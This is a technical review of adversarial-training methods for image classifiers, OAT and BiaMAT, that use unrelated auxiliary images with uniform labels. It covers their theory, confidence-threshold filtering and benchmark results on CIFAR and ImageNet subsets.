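Lee and colleagues explain OAT with a Gaussian model of features instead of pixels. A fixed feature extractor turns each image into the numbers z₁, …, z_{d+1}, of which only z₁ is robust. The primary task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. For a primary image, z₁ has mean y and every non-robust feature has mean ηy. For an unrelated image, z₁ has mean 0, because the image shows neither class, but the non-robust features have mean ηq, where q is a hidden sign, +1 or −1, that a person could not guess from the image. Lee and colleagues thus assume that the two datasets share their non-robust features.

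The classifier gives class +1 the probability σ(w·z), where σ is the logistic function. At first, w₁ is 0 and every other weight is 1/d. With these weights, the classifier averages the non-robust features, which makes it accurate on clean images but easy to attack. With two classes, the uniform label is a target probability of 1/2.

The attack comes first. The loss grows as the output moves away from 1/2 in either direction. The features of an unrelated image already lean towards q, so the attacker pushes them further the same way:

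$$z_k \;\to\; \bar{z}_k = z_k + \lambda q, \qquad k \ge 2$$

where λ is the size of the push. The attacker gains nothing by moving z₁, since its weight is zero.

The network then updates its weights on the attacked features. The gradient for each weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \bar{z}_k\Big(\sigma(w\cdot\bar{z}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)$$

After the attack the output is close to 1 if q = +1 and close to 0 if q = −1, so the bracket is about q/2. The attacked feature has mean (η + λ)q. Since q² = 1, the average gradient is (η + λ)/2, which is positive for both values of q. Gradient descent therefore lowers the weight of every non-robust feature. The gradient for w₁ averages zero, because z₁ is unrelated to q.

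That protection disappears once the classifier uses the robust feature, as it must to classify anything under attack. Their third theorem covers this case. If w₁ is positive, the attacker can raise the loss by moving z₁ as well, and the average gradients become

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}\Big] \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}\Big] \approx \frac{\eta+\lambda}{2}$$

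Now the robust feature also loses weight, but more slowly than the non-robust features (half as fast if η equals λ). Only the primary images can increase w₁ again, so α must be large enough to suppress the non-robust features but small enough for the primary images to restore the robust one.

An "unrelated" image that does show one of the classes can be modeled by giving its robust feature a mean of q instead of 0. In this modified model, the gradient for w₁ rises to (1 + λ)/2, and if η is below 1, the robust feature loses weight faster than the others. Lee and Lee later found that OAT lowered robust accuracy when the auxiliary images were ImageNet photographs resembling CIFAR-10.

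The proof also assumes that the two kinds of feature are cleanly separated before the last layer. Later in 2021, Park, Song and colleagues objected in *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data* that real networks mix them. An image with equal scores for all classes lies on the boundary between the classes, so training on many such images may draw the classes together. They measured the similarity between the last-layer features of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, where 1 means that the features point in the same direction. Similarity was 0.116 after ordinary training and 0.286 when scene photographs with uniform labels were added to that training.

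Their alternative pushes the features of unrelated images towards zero and leaves the predictions alone. It reduced the similarity to 0.095. Clean accuracy was 95.02%, compared with 94.61% for uniform labels and 94.22% without extra images. The objection therefore seems to identify a real side effect, but uniform labels still improved clean accuracy. Park and colleagues also tried their method in adversarial training, but did not compare it with OAT in that setting. It raised accuracy under PGD from 44.26% to 45.48%.

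### Evidence that datasets share non-robust features

Lee and colleagues took the assumption of shared features from work on transferable attacks. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a network to perturb paintings, comics or chest X-rays so as to change a classifier's prediction. They then used the same network to perturb ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 10/255. In the best case, about 99% of the attacks succeeded.

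In such cases, the classifier that guided the training had learned from ImageNet, and only the images came from elsewhere. OAT similarly attacks unrelated images through the primary task's classifier. A harder test is whether two datasets independently teach networks the same features. When Naseer and colleagues used a chest X-ray classifier as the guide, perturbations learned on paintings changed 31.5% of the predictions of one standard ImageNet network. Random noise of the same size changed 18.1%, and perturbations learned on the X-rays changed 22.0%. By this measure, the features overlap modestly.

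Shared features would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed images whose labels matched only the perturbations. The designs that learned most from these images were also misled most often by attacks made for a different network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports, however, that attacks hardly transfer between networks trained by different methods, such as with and without labels. Non-robust features may therefore be common to classifiers trained on labels and not to image data in general. That would limit the explanation to such classifiers without undermining OAT, which trains no other kind.

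The most direct evidence comes from a method almost identical to OAT that another group published a year earlier. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, wanted classifiers that stay unsure about unfamiliar images even under attack. They limited the total (Euclidean) length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value, so their figures are not comparable with those at 8/255. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack at a length of 0.5:

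| CIFAR-10 images in training | Unrelated images in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | none | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| unaltered | unaltered, uniform labels | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| unaltered | attacked, uniform labels | 94.1 | 52.3 |
| attacked | none | 90.8 | 70.4 |
| attacked | attacked, uniform labels | 91.1 | 73.3 |

The classifier in the third row never trained on an attacked CIFAR-10 image, yet it withstood the attack on more than half of the test images, so what it learned from attacks on other images evidently carried over. The second row is outlier exposure. It scored zero, so the uniform label does nothing for robustness unless training also attacks the unrelated images. The effect varied with the dataset, and the third row's training method reached 28.8% on SVHN but only 6.2% on a subset of ImageNet, where the attack was larger.

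### Results under AutoAttack

For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues took their unrelated images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They trained an eleven-class selector like the one used for robust self-training, ranked the collection by confidence in the eleventh class ("none of these"), and kept the top million images. OAT therefore also used a confidence ranking, but took images from the opposite end. Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure for CIFAR-100. For their third primary dataset, ten ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, they used images from the other 990 classes as auxiliary data.

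| Primary dataset | Training | Clean (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | CW, 100 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | plain adversarial | 87.48 | 49.92 | 50.80 | 48.29 |
| | plain + OAT | 86.63 | 56.77 | 52.38 | 49.98 |
| | TRADES | 85.24 | 55.69 | 54.04 | 52.83 |
| | TRADES + OAT | 86.76 | 59.66 | 55.71 | 54.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | plain adversarial | 61.37 | 24.66 | 24.68 | 22.76 |
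| | plain + OAT | 61.54 | 30.02 | 27.85 | 25.36 |
| | TRADES | 58.84 | 30.24 | 27.97 | 26.91 |
| | TRADES + OAT | 63.07 | 34.23 | 29.02 | 27.83 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | plain adversarial | 82.80 | 48.77 | 48.86 | 48.34 |
| | plain + OAT | 81.91 | 59.03 | 54.69 | 53.83 |

OAT improved robust accuracy in all five comparisons. The gains under AutoAttack were 1.69 and 1.80 points on CIFAR-10, 2.60 and 0.92 on CIFAR-100, and 5.49 on the ImageNet classes. The CIFAR-10 gains are much smaller than the roughly six points that robust self-training gained from relevant images. CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another, reached 49.05% with plain adversarial training and no extra data, and its gain was a little under half of OAT's.

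The larger gain on ImageNet may be due to the small primary dataset, which had only 9,894 training images. In ordinary training with uniform labels, the gain was also larger when there were fewer primary images. Adding the unrelated images raised clean accuracy from 65.44% to 72.49% with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, and from 94.46% to 95.20% with all 50,000. But the ImageNet experiment also used a different network and took its auxiliary images from the same source as the primary ones, and these differences could also explain the larger gain.

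Clean accuracy fell more when Lee and colleagues used ten dog breeds as the ImageNet classes. Adding auxiliary images from the rest of ImageNet raised accuracy under a 20-step CW attack from 14.81% to 17.10%, but lowered clean accuracy from 53.64% to 48.24%. The researchers suspect that small images of similar breeds give the network too few useful features to begin with, so suppressing features does more harm.

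### The smaller gain against CW attacks

Testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated OAT's benefit. On CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, OAT gained 6.85 points under PGD and 1.58 under CW, and the AutoAttack result is close to the CW one. Raising α from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 57.45% to 59.48% but reduced accuracy under 20-step CW, the stronger attack, from 52.65% to 51.24%. Tuning α with PGD would therefore have led to a value that made the network less robust to CW.

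Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation. They attribute it to CW using gradient information more selectively and to unrelated images containing few of the non-robust features that CW exploits. OAT also cannot easily generate CW attacks during training, because an image with a uniform label has no correct class for the attack to replace with a specific other class.

The way PGD works may explain part of the gap. With the cross-entropy loss, PGD raises the scores of all wrong classes in proportion to their current probabilities. If uniform labels teach the network to spread probability more evenly across the wrong classes, PGD is spread across many classes, whereas CW targets the highest-scoring wrong class. Some of the gain under PGD would then reflect a change in confidence rather than robustness. The group did not test this, but the AutoAttack results show that the improvement does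 not come from confidence alone.

### House numbers, cartoons and clothes

To see how unrelated the images could be, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with house numbers from SVHN, pictures of *Simpsons* characters, or photographs of fashion products. They used only 20-step attacks for this comparison.

| Unrelated images | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | CW, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
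| None | 87.48 | 50.41 | 51.11 |
| SVHN | 86.16 | 53.70 | 52.21 |
| Simpsons | 86.79 | 53.88 | 52.15 |
| Fashion | 85.84 | 53.27 | 51.70 |

All three sets improved accuracy under both attacks but reduced clean accuracy somewhat. The gains under CW are about one point or less, however, and may disappear under AutoAttack. In a later experiment with a slightly smaller network, Lee and Lee gave uniform labels to all of SVHN and measured 48.53% under AutoAttack, the same as their baseline. With uniformly labeled CIFAR-100 images, the same network reached 49.89%. The evidence that any image dataset improves robustness is therefore weaker than the evidence that varied photographs do.

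The fashion photographs, which have no background, helped least. On the ten ImageNet classes, another dataset without backgrounds also helped less than the scene images in Places365. Lee and colleagues suggest that non-robust features come from the visual complexity of images, so plain images contain fewer of them. This is a guess based on a handful of datasets, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict how much a dataset will help before training with it. Park and colleagues left the same problem open for their own method.

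### Adding unrelated images to pseudo-labelled ones

Lee and colleagues expected OAT to help less as the number of relevant training images grew, because these images suppress non-robust features as well as teaching robust ones. OAT still improved accuracy under PGD when they added it to training with many of the pseudo-labelled web images from robust self-training. It also improved the accuracy of the full robust self-training method under AutoAttack. They suggest that some pseudo-labels are wrong and that the uniform labels keep the network from memorising these errors.

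The mix of images may be another reason. Each batch of the combined method had 64 CIFAR-10 images, 128 pseudo-labelled images and 64 unrelated ones. That is two pseudo-labelled images for every CIFAR-10 image, whereas robust self-training used one. Gowal and colleagues gained almost a point from a similar shift alone. A fair test of OAT would compare it with robust self-training at the same two-to-one ratio, but the OAT group did not report that comparison.

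## BiaMAT: how a confidence threshold sorts auxiliary images

Robust self-training needs auxiliary images of the primary classes, while OAT needs images of other things. ImageNet has many of both. Biased multi-domain adversarial training (BiaMAT), which Lee and Lee presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2023, can use both kinds because it sorts the images during training. An image on which the network is confident keeps its original label, such as "timber wolf", and every other image gets a uniform label. The method discards no images and needs no separate selector, but the auxiliary dataset must be labeled.

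### One feature extractor, two heads

A BiaMAT network has a feature extractor g, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and two classifiers, called heads, which take those numbers as input. The primary head gives a probability for each primary class, and the auxiliary head gives one for each auxiliary class. With CIFAR-10 as the primary dataset and ImageNet as the auxiliary one, the primary head has 10 outputs and the auxiliary head has 1,000. The extractor followed by the primary head is called h_pri, and the extractor followed by the auxiliary head is called h_aux.

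Each training step uses a batch B of primary images and a batch B̃ of auxiliary images, which the method splits into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell_{\text{adv}}(x, y; h_{\text{pri}}) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|\tilde{B}|}\Big[\sum_{\text{high}}\ell_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}; h_{\text{aux}}) + \sum_{\text{low}}\ell_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{x}, t_{\text{unif}}; h_{\text{pri}})\Big]$$

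where ℓ_adv is an adversarial loss, either the plain one or TRADES. The first sum is ordinary adversarial training on the primary dataset. In the second, high-confidence images train the auxiliary head with their own labels ỹ. In the third, low-confidence images train the primary head with the uniform label, exactly as in OAT. The attack on each image targets the head that the image trains.

BiaMAT divides both auxiliary sums by the size of the whole auxiliary batch, so an image has the same weight in either group. Lee and Lee use 128 primary and 128 auxiliary images per step, so an auxiliary image counts as much as a primary one when α is 1 and half as much when α is 0.5. BiaMAT is "biased" because only the primary task matters, whereas multi-domain learning usually aims for good average accuracy over several datasets. The finished classifier is h_pri.

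The auxiliary head avoids the problem of training on wrong pseudo-labels. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a wolf a probability of 0.45 for dog. Robust self-training would label the photograph "dog" if it ranked high enough. BiaMAT uses the score only as a sign that the picture shares something with the primary classes. The auxiliary head then learns to recognise a timber wolf, and the shared extractor may learn features of legs, ears and fur that also help with recognising dogs.

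BiaMAT sends low-confidence images to the primary head because the network must stop relying on non-robust features there. After its warm-up, BiaMAT would become OAT if every image fell below the threshold, or plain multi-domain training on both sets of labels if every image passed.

Almost all of the added training time comes from using the extra images, not from sorting them. On one GPU, plain adversarial training on a CIFAR dataset took 34 hours. Adding auxiliary images without sorting them raised this to 56 hours, and sorting added another half hour. OAT avoided most of this increase by replacing half of the primary images in each batch, whereas BiaMAT doubles the batch.

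### Setting the threshold and sorting the images

Lee and Lee give the procedure as an algorithm:

1. Train h_pri on the primary dataset alone, with adversarial training, for five warm-up epochs.
2. Calculate the network's mean confidence on a batch of unperturbed primary images and multiply it by a constant π. The result is the threshold ω:

$$\omega = \pi \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\max_j\, h_{\text{pri}}(x)_j$$

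3. Draw a batch from each dataset and calculate the confidence of h_pri on each unperturbed auxiliary image.
4. Put images with confidence below ω in the low group and the others in the high group.
5. Attack all the images, compute the loss above and update the network. Repeat from step 3 until training ends.

Here π is a setting the researchers choose, not the number 3.14. Training lasts 100 epochs with the plain loss and 110 with TRADES, including the warm-up.

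The algorithm sets ω once but sorts the images again at every step, so the same image can have a uniform label early in training and its own label later, or the reverse. Robust self-training instead fixes its selection before the robust network starts training.

As printed, the algorithm takes the mean confidence from the last warm-up batch. A batch of 128 images gives a precise enough estimate. If confidence varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, the mean would have a standard error of 0.25/√128, or about 0.02, and with π at 0.55 the threshold would be off by about 0.01. The timing is a bigger source of uncertainty, because warm-up ends after five epochs, a twentieth of the training, when the network is still changing quickly.

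However, adversarial training should make the network's own confidence a better guide for sorting than an ordinary classifier's. BiaMAT has to identify the auxiliary images that share robust features with the primary classes. Lee and Lee argue that people can see robust features, so this amounts to the familiar problem of detecting out-of-distribution images, for which confidence is a standard tool. But an ordinary classifier may be confident because of non-robust features, which an adversarially trained network relies on less. The drawback is that the network is still a weak classifier after five epochs.

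### A batch of four images

The following example uses invented numbers throughout. CIFAR-10 is the primary dataset and ImageNet the auxiliary one. After the warm-up, the mean confidence on primary images is 0.60. With π at 0.55, the threshold is 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33. The next auxiliary batch has four images:

| ImageNet label | Most likely CIFAR-10 class | Confidence | Head | Training label | Loss under attack |
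|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warplane | airplane | 0.72 | auxiliary | warplane | 3.00 |
| timber wolf | dog | 0.45 | auxiliary | timber wolf | 3.91 |
| tabby cat, half under a blanket | cat | 0.30 | primary | 0.1 for each class | 2.76 |
| soup bowl | frog | 0.19 | primary | 0.1 for each class | 2.53 |

Under attack, the auxiliary head gives "warplane" a probability of 0.05 and "timber wolf" 0.02, so their losses are −ln 0.05 = 3.00 and −ln 0.02 = 3.91. For the soup bowl, the attack raises the probability of frog to 0.40 and leaves 0.067 for each of the other nine classes. For the cat, it raises the top probability to 0.55 and leaves 0.05 for each of the others.

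The mean of the four losses is 3.05. An α of 1 adds all of it to the loss on the primary images, and an α of 0.5 adds 1.52.

The cat is in the wrong group because its confidence fell just short of the threshold, so the network is trained to give a uniform prediction for a picture of a cat. The cross-entropy with a uniform label over ten classes can't go below ln 10, or 2.30. The loss exceeds this minimum by 0.23 for the soup bowl and 0.46 for the cat, so the network has more to correct on the cat. In general, the uniform label acts most strongly on images that the attacked network assigns firmly to a primary class, and some of these will really show one.

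Accepting an image from outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes can be harmless. The wolf belongs to none of them, but its label is correct and its shape resembles a dog's. A more serious mistake would be to accept a photograph that passes the threshold because of its background or a chance resemblance. The auxiliary head would then learn shapes that don't help with CIFAR-10.

### From shuffled labels to uniform labels

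Lee and Lee arrived at the uniform label through an older experiment with shuffled labels. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks on several tasks at once, with a shared hidden layer and a separate output for each task. One network predicted the steering direction from simulated road images, and its eight additional outputs predicted quantities such as the position of the road's left edge and the number of lanes. Training on all nine tasks reduced the steering error by 15.9% compared with the best network trained on steering alone, although both networks used the same images.

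The extra tasks could have produced the gain regardless of their content, because additional outputs add noise to training, which sometimes helps, and change how quickly the lower layer learns. To rule out such explanations, Caruana randomly reassigned the extra labels among the training examples and left the steering labels unchanged. This kept the distribution of the extra labels but removed their connection with the images. The benefit disappeared, so it must have come from the information in the labels.

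Caruana used shuffling as a control, while Lee and Lee use it to prevent harm. If random labels contain no information about an image, an auxiliary task with random labels can't teach the network the shapes of kitchens or house numbers. Such a task was useless in Caruana's experiments, but it can still be useful in adversarial training because the network also learns from the attack.

### What the theorems prove

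Lee and Lee adapt the Gaussian model from OAT. Auxiliary images now also have a class y (+1 or −1), so their robust feature z₁ has mean y and each non-robust feature has mean ηy. The classifier again starts with a weight of 1/d on each non-robust feature and none on z₁. The attacker can shift every feature by λ, where η < λ < 1, which is enough to reverse the sign of a non-robust feature's mean but not that of the robust feature's mean. The theorems describe the gradient with respect to the features, rather than the classifier's weights as in OAT, because the shared extractor receives this gradient.

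The first theorem covers auxiliary images with their own labels, in the case where the two tasks are perfectly correlated. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature against the label, so its mean moves from ηy to (η − λ)y and changes sign. The gradient for that feature is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{d}\big(\sigma(w\cdot\bar{z}) - t\big), \qquad k \ge 2$$

where z̄ is the attacked image and t is 1 for class +1 and 0 for class −1. The term in brackets is negative for class +1 and positive for class −1, so the gradient has the same sign as the mean of the attacked feature. Gradient descent moves the feature in the opposite direction, towards zero, and the extractor learns to make less of it. The average gradient also equals the one from a primary image. In this idealised case, an auxiliary image does as much to suppress non-robust features as an additional primary image would.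 This is the "data amplification" of the paper's title, a term that Caruana used for the way related tasks can act like a larger training set.

The second theorem replaces the labels with random ones. Let r be a random label, +1 or −1, with no relation to the image. The attacker now works against r and moves the mean of each non-robust feature to ηy − λr. Because λ is larger than η, this has the sign of −r whatever the image shows. The attack also turns the classifier's output against r, to (1 − ζr)/2 for some ζ between 0 and 1, so the gradient is

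$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\frac{1-\zeta r}{2} - \frac{1+r}{2}\Big) = -\frac{r(1+\zeta)}{2d}$$

This too has the sign of −r, so gradient descent again shrinks the feature. The label doesn't need to be correct, because the attack creates a link between the label and the non-robust features, and training then removes that link. Caruana trained his networks without an attack, which would explain why shuffled labels didn't help them.

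(The paper states that these signs hold with high probability. For a single feature this is too strong, since the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the attack shifts it by less than that. The argument works for the average over many features or images.)

The third theorem gives the robust feature a positive weight w₁. The attack is too small to reverse this feature on average, so the feature keeps the sign of y. The gradient for this feature is −r·w₁(1 + ζ)/2. The update strengthens the robust feature when r matches y and weakens it otherwise, and over infinitely many images the two effects cancel. Random labels therefore suppress non-robust features and leave the robust one unchanged on average, which is what BiaMAT needs for unrelated images.

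In a batch of 128 random labels, matches and mismatches rarely balance exactly. The imbalance is typically about 1/√128, or 9%, of the full effect. Its direction changes randomly at each step, which disturbs what the network learns from the primary images. Lee and Lee remove this noise by using the average of all possible labels, the uniform label. A separate derivation in their appendix confirms that non-robust features still shrink.

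Replacing random labels with the uniform label changes more than the noise, because the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the label. The attacker pushes an image away from a random label, but with the uniform label pushes it further towards the class it already resembles. The robust feature then shrinks as well, as in OAT's third theorem. The balance that BiaMAT's third theorem proves for random labels therefore does not hold for uniform labels when the image shows a primary class. Images like the cat under the blanket do some harm in the low group, so a filter is needed to keep them out.

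### Where the theory stops

The theorems don't show that the filter prevents negative transfer, because the theoretical model includes only auxiliary features that the primary task also has. Lee and Lee say in their appendix that harm from features exclusive to the auxiliary task "cannot be described in our model". Yet the filter is needed because of such features, like the layout of rooms and streets in photographs of scenes.

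The model also has a single number, γ, for how closely the two tasks are related. It scales both the robust and non-robust features by |γ|, so a smaller |γ| means that the auxiliary images share less of both with the primary task. No value of γ describes an image that shares only non-robust features, which is the kind that should receive a uniform label. The model for OAT does allow for such images.

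The theorems give a reason to treat the two kinds of image differently, but they do not involve confidence thresholds. Whether the network's confidence can separate the two kinds has to be tested by experiment.

Caruana's work suggests that two heads may offer some protection even without a filter, because each head can learn small weights for hidden units that don't help its task. When Caruana trained one network on 120 related functions, functions with no variables in common tended to use different hidden units. Similarly, some of the extractor's features in BiaMAT could serve only the auxiliary head. But this requires spare capacity, and adversarial training already needs larger networks than ordinary training does.

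### Why the threshold is relative

A confidence of 0.5 can be high for one network and low for another. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same designs. On both CIFAR datasets, the robust networks were generally less confident, even on unaltered images. Confidence also depended on the design. An ensemble of three networks and a network that normalises its features and weights were both much less confident than the rest, whether or not they were adversarially trained.

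BiaMAT sets its threshold at about half the network's confidence on the primary images. With a fixed threshold, researchers would have to find a new value for each network and dataset.

*AdaMatch* (Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021) had already done this for training on labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from another. It set the threshold to 0.9 times the classifier's mean confidence on the labelled images, because confidence depends on how well a model can learn the task, which varies between datasets. If the mean confidence were 0.80, the classifier would need a confidence of at least 0.72 on an unlabelled image to give it a pseudo-label.

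The higher factor suits AdaMatch better than BiaMAT, which has two reasons to use a lower threshold. First, AdaMatch gives each accepted image a guessed label, so a wrong acceptance can teach the network something false. In BiaMAT, an accepted image keeps its correct label, which is used on a separate head. Second, rejection has a stronger effect in BiaMAT, which trains the network to be unsure about the rejected image, while AdaMatch only leaves the image out of that step's loss.

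Berthelot and colleagues also recalculate the mean for every batch, so their threshold changes as the network learns, while BiaMAT keeps the threshold it had at the end of the warm-up. *FixBi* (2020), another method for training across two sources, notes that networks start with low confidence and become more confident during training, so a fixed threshold can end up with nearly all images on one side. *FixBi* instead sets its threshold from the mean and standard deviation of each batch.

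In the four-image example, suppose the mean confidence on primary images later rises from 0.60 to 0.80. BiaMAT's fixed threshold of 0.33 would then be 41% of the mean instead of 55%, whereas a recalculated threshold would be 0.44. An auxiliary image with a confidence of 0.40 would be above the fixed threshold but below the recalculated one. If confidence on auxiliary images rose similarly, more of them would move to the high group. The uniform labels counteract this by lowering confidence on unrelated images, so the net change depends on which effect is stronger.

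### The settings for π and α

Lee and Lee list these settings, where ImgNet100 is a random set of 100 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels and ImgNet900 is the other 900:

| Primary dataset | Loss | Auxiliary datasets | α | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | plain | SVHN, CIFAR-100, Places365, ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | CIFAR-100, Places365, ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | plain | Places365, ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.50 |
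| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | Places365, ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| ImgNet100 | plain | Places365, ImgNet900 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Neither setting depends on the auxiliary dataset, so someone could try a new one without tuning the filter again. With the plain loss, values near 1.0 for α and 0.5 for π worked for all three primary datasets. With TRADES, the best settings depended on the primary task. The researchers chose a smaller α for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100 because the primary training loss on CIFAR-10 is lower, and the auxiliary loss would otherwise have too much influence.

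They also warn that the filter becomes sensitive to π when the primary task is difficult, because the threshold depends on the network's confidence, which is still low on the primary task's classes. In a hypothetical case where the mean confidence after the warm-up on CIFAR-100 is 0.20, π = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.10 and π = 0.3 gives 0.06. A small change in π could then move a large share of the images from one group to the other.

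Confidence also can't fall below 1/c, where c is the number of primary classes, because it is the largest of c probabilities that add up to 1. With ten classes the minimum is 0.1. If the mean confidence after the warm-up were only 0.18, π = 0.55 would give a threshold of 0.099, and every auxiliary image would pass. Measuring how far confidence lies above 1/c would avoid this problem but depart from the published rule.

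TRADES caused another problem on CIFAR-100 because its attack relies on the network's own predictions for clean images, which are often wrong early in training on a hard dataset. Lee and Lee therefore switched to cross-entropy with labels for the auxiliary images and kept the TRADES loss for the primary images.

### Can early sorting errors become permanent?

Lee and Lee expect the low group to improve the filter as training goes on. Uniform labels lower the network's confidence on unrelated images, as in outlier exposure, so the confidence gap between related and unrelated images should widen. Judging from the algorithm, the same process may also preserve mistakes, but the published experiments do not test this directly.

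The half-hidden cat has a confidence of 0.30, just below the threshold of 0.33, so the network receives a uniform label for it and learns to lower its confidence. The next time the image comes up, it may score 0.25 and receive a uniform label again, which lowers its confidence further. Each repetition makes the original shortfall of 0.03 harder to undo.

The opposite error, keeping an image that should have been rejected, is less likely to persist. A soup bowl that scores 0.35 goes to the auxiliary head, where training on its own label does not directly change the primary head's confidence in it. Other pictures of bowls and plates receive uniform labels, which train the primary head to give low confidence to such images. The misplaced bowl may then drop below the threshold even though it never received a uniform label itself. If this is right, BiaMAT should reject more of the images near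 its threshold over time, including some useful ones.

Two things counteract this. The primary dataset contains thousands of images labelled "cat", and each counts at least as much as an auxiliary image, so the network's confidence on ordinary pictures of cats should keep rising. Related auxiliary images in the high group may also improve the features that the primary head uses. The images most at risk are therefore those that differ from typical primary images, such as pictures of animals that are partly hidden or in unusual poses, and the network may also have the most to learn from these.

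How often each auxiliary image is repeated also affects which filtering errors can last. With CIFAR-10 as the primary dataset and equal batches, the network trains on about 4.75 million auxiliary images, counting repeats, in the 95 epochs after the warm-up. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so each appears fewer than four times on average. That is hardly enough for the network to memorise a particular cat as unfamiliar, so any lasting error would have to affect whole types of image, such as cats under blankets. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, so each appears about 95 times, and the network could also learn a wrong decision about an individual image.

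A direct test would record each image's group throughout training and compare it with the predictions of a classifier that was not trained on the auxiliary data. If many images that this classifier labelled as cats or ships stayed in the low group to the end, the errors would be permanent. Recalculating the threshold would not fully solve the problem, because the threshold would rise with the confidence on primary images and leave the rejected images even further below it. A longer warm-up, or a period without uniform labels for images close to the threshold, would address the cause more directly. Lee and Lee leave an adaptive threshold to future work.

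## BiaMAT: what the experiments show about the filter

In Lee and Lee's experiments, BiaMAT's filter prevented the one clear case of harm, in which house numbers from SVHN made a CIFAR-10 classifier less robust. The other auxiliary datasets did little or no harm even without a filter. With these datasets, the filter scored at most 0.45 points higher than the better of two unfiltered methods, a margin that could be due to chance. A simpler rule, which kept only the 100,000 ImageNet images most similar to CIFAR-10, produced almost the same robust accuracy.

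### Own labels, uniform labels and the filter

For each auxiliary dataset, Lee and Lee trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers with the plain adversarial loss. One used the auxiliary images' own labels throughout, one used uniform labels throughout, and one used the filter. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A classifier trained without auxiliary data reached 48.53%.

| Auxiliary dataset | Own labels (%) | Uniform labels (%) | Filter (%) | Filter's lead over the better unfiltered result (points) |
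|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.44 | 48.53 | 48.61 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.48 | 49.89 | 50.08 | 0.19 |
| Places365 | 48.88 | 49.24 | 49.48 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | 50.33 | 49.81 | 50.78 | 0.45 |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a hundredth of a percentage point is one image. Adding SVHN with its own labels reduced the number of correctly classified images by 109. Adding CIFAR-100 with its own labels reduced it by a negligible five, and the other two datasets increased it. Lee and Lee call the labels of SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Places365 detrimental because uniform labels gave better results. This is negative transfer only in their weaker sense, and SVHN was the only case in the strict sense for the filter to correct.

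The filter corrected that case by rejecting most of the images. During training, it gave uniform labels to most of SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Places365, while a much larger share of ImageNet kept its own labels. For SVHN, this was close to giving every image a uniform label, which had already brought accuracy back to the baseline, so the house numbers no longer hurt accuracy but didn't improve it either.

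Giving all auxiliary data uniform labels is a strong alternative to the filter. It never reduced robust accuracy below the baseline, and it needs neither a threshold nor labelled auxiliary data. Average robust accuracy over the four datasets was 49.37% with uniform labels, 48.78% with the datasets' own labels and 49.74% with the filter. Two thirds of the filter's lead over uniform labels comes from ImageNet, the only dataset whose own labels worked better than uniform ones. The filter's practical advantage is that it can be used without knowing beforehand which of the two labellings suits a dataset better.

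### How much could be chance?

Lee and Lee don't report how much these results vary over repeated runs. The attack adds little noise. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks, and each network's score barely changed. Differences between training runs matter more. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points in accuracy under 100-step PGD over five runs of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. For two other forms of adversarial training, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports only 0.06 to 0.07 points over three runs.

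If the results of BiaMAT's networks have a standard deviation of 0.18 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.18, or about 0.26. The 1.09 points lost to SVHN are about four times that and probably real. The filter's leads of 0.08, 0.19 and 0.24 points are all smaller than 0.26, and its lead of 0.45 is less than twice as large. If the standard deviation were 0.07, the lower estimate, every lead except the one on SVHN would look fairly solid. The filter also came first on all four datasets, which counts in its favour.

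An experiment on π, the factor that sets the threshold, gives a less favourable picture. A larger π means that more auxiliary images receive uniform labels. Lee and Lee tried six values, with CIFAR-10 as the primary dataset and ImageNet as the auxiliary one:

| π | Plain loss, AutoAttack (%) | TRADES, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 49.85 | 56.42 |
| 0.50 | 50.35 | 56.64 |
| 0.55 | 50.78 | 56.21 |
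| 0.60 | 50.32 | 54.70 |
| 0.65 | 50.35 | 54.95 |
| 0.70 | 50.69 | 54.04 |

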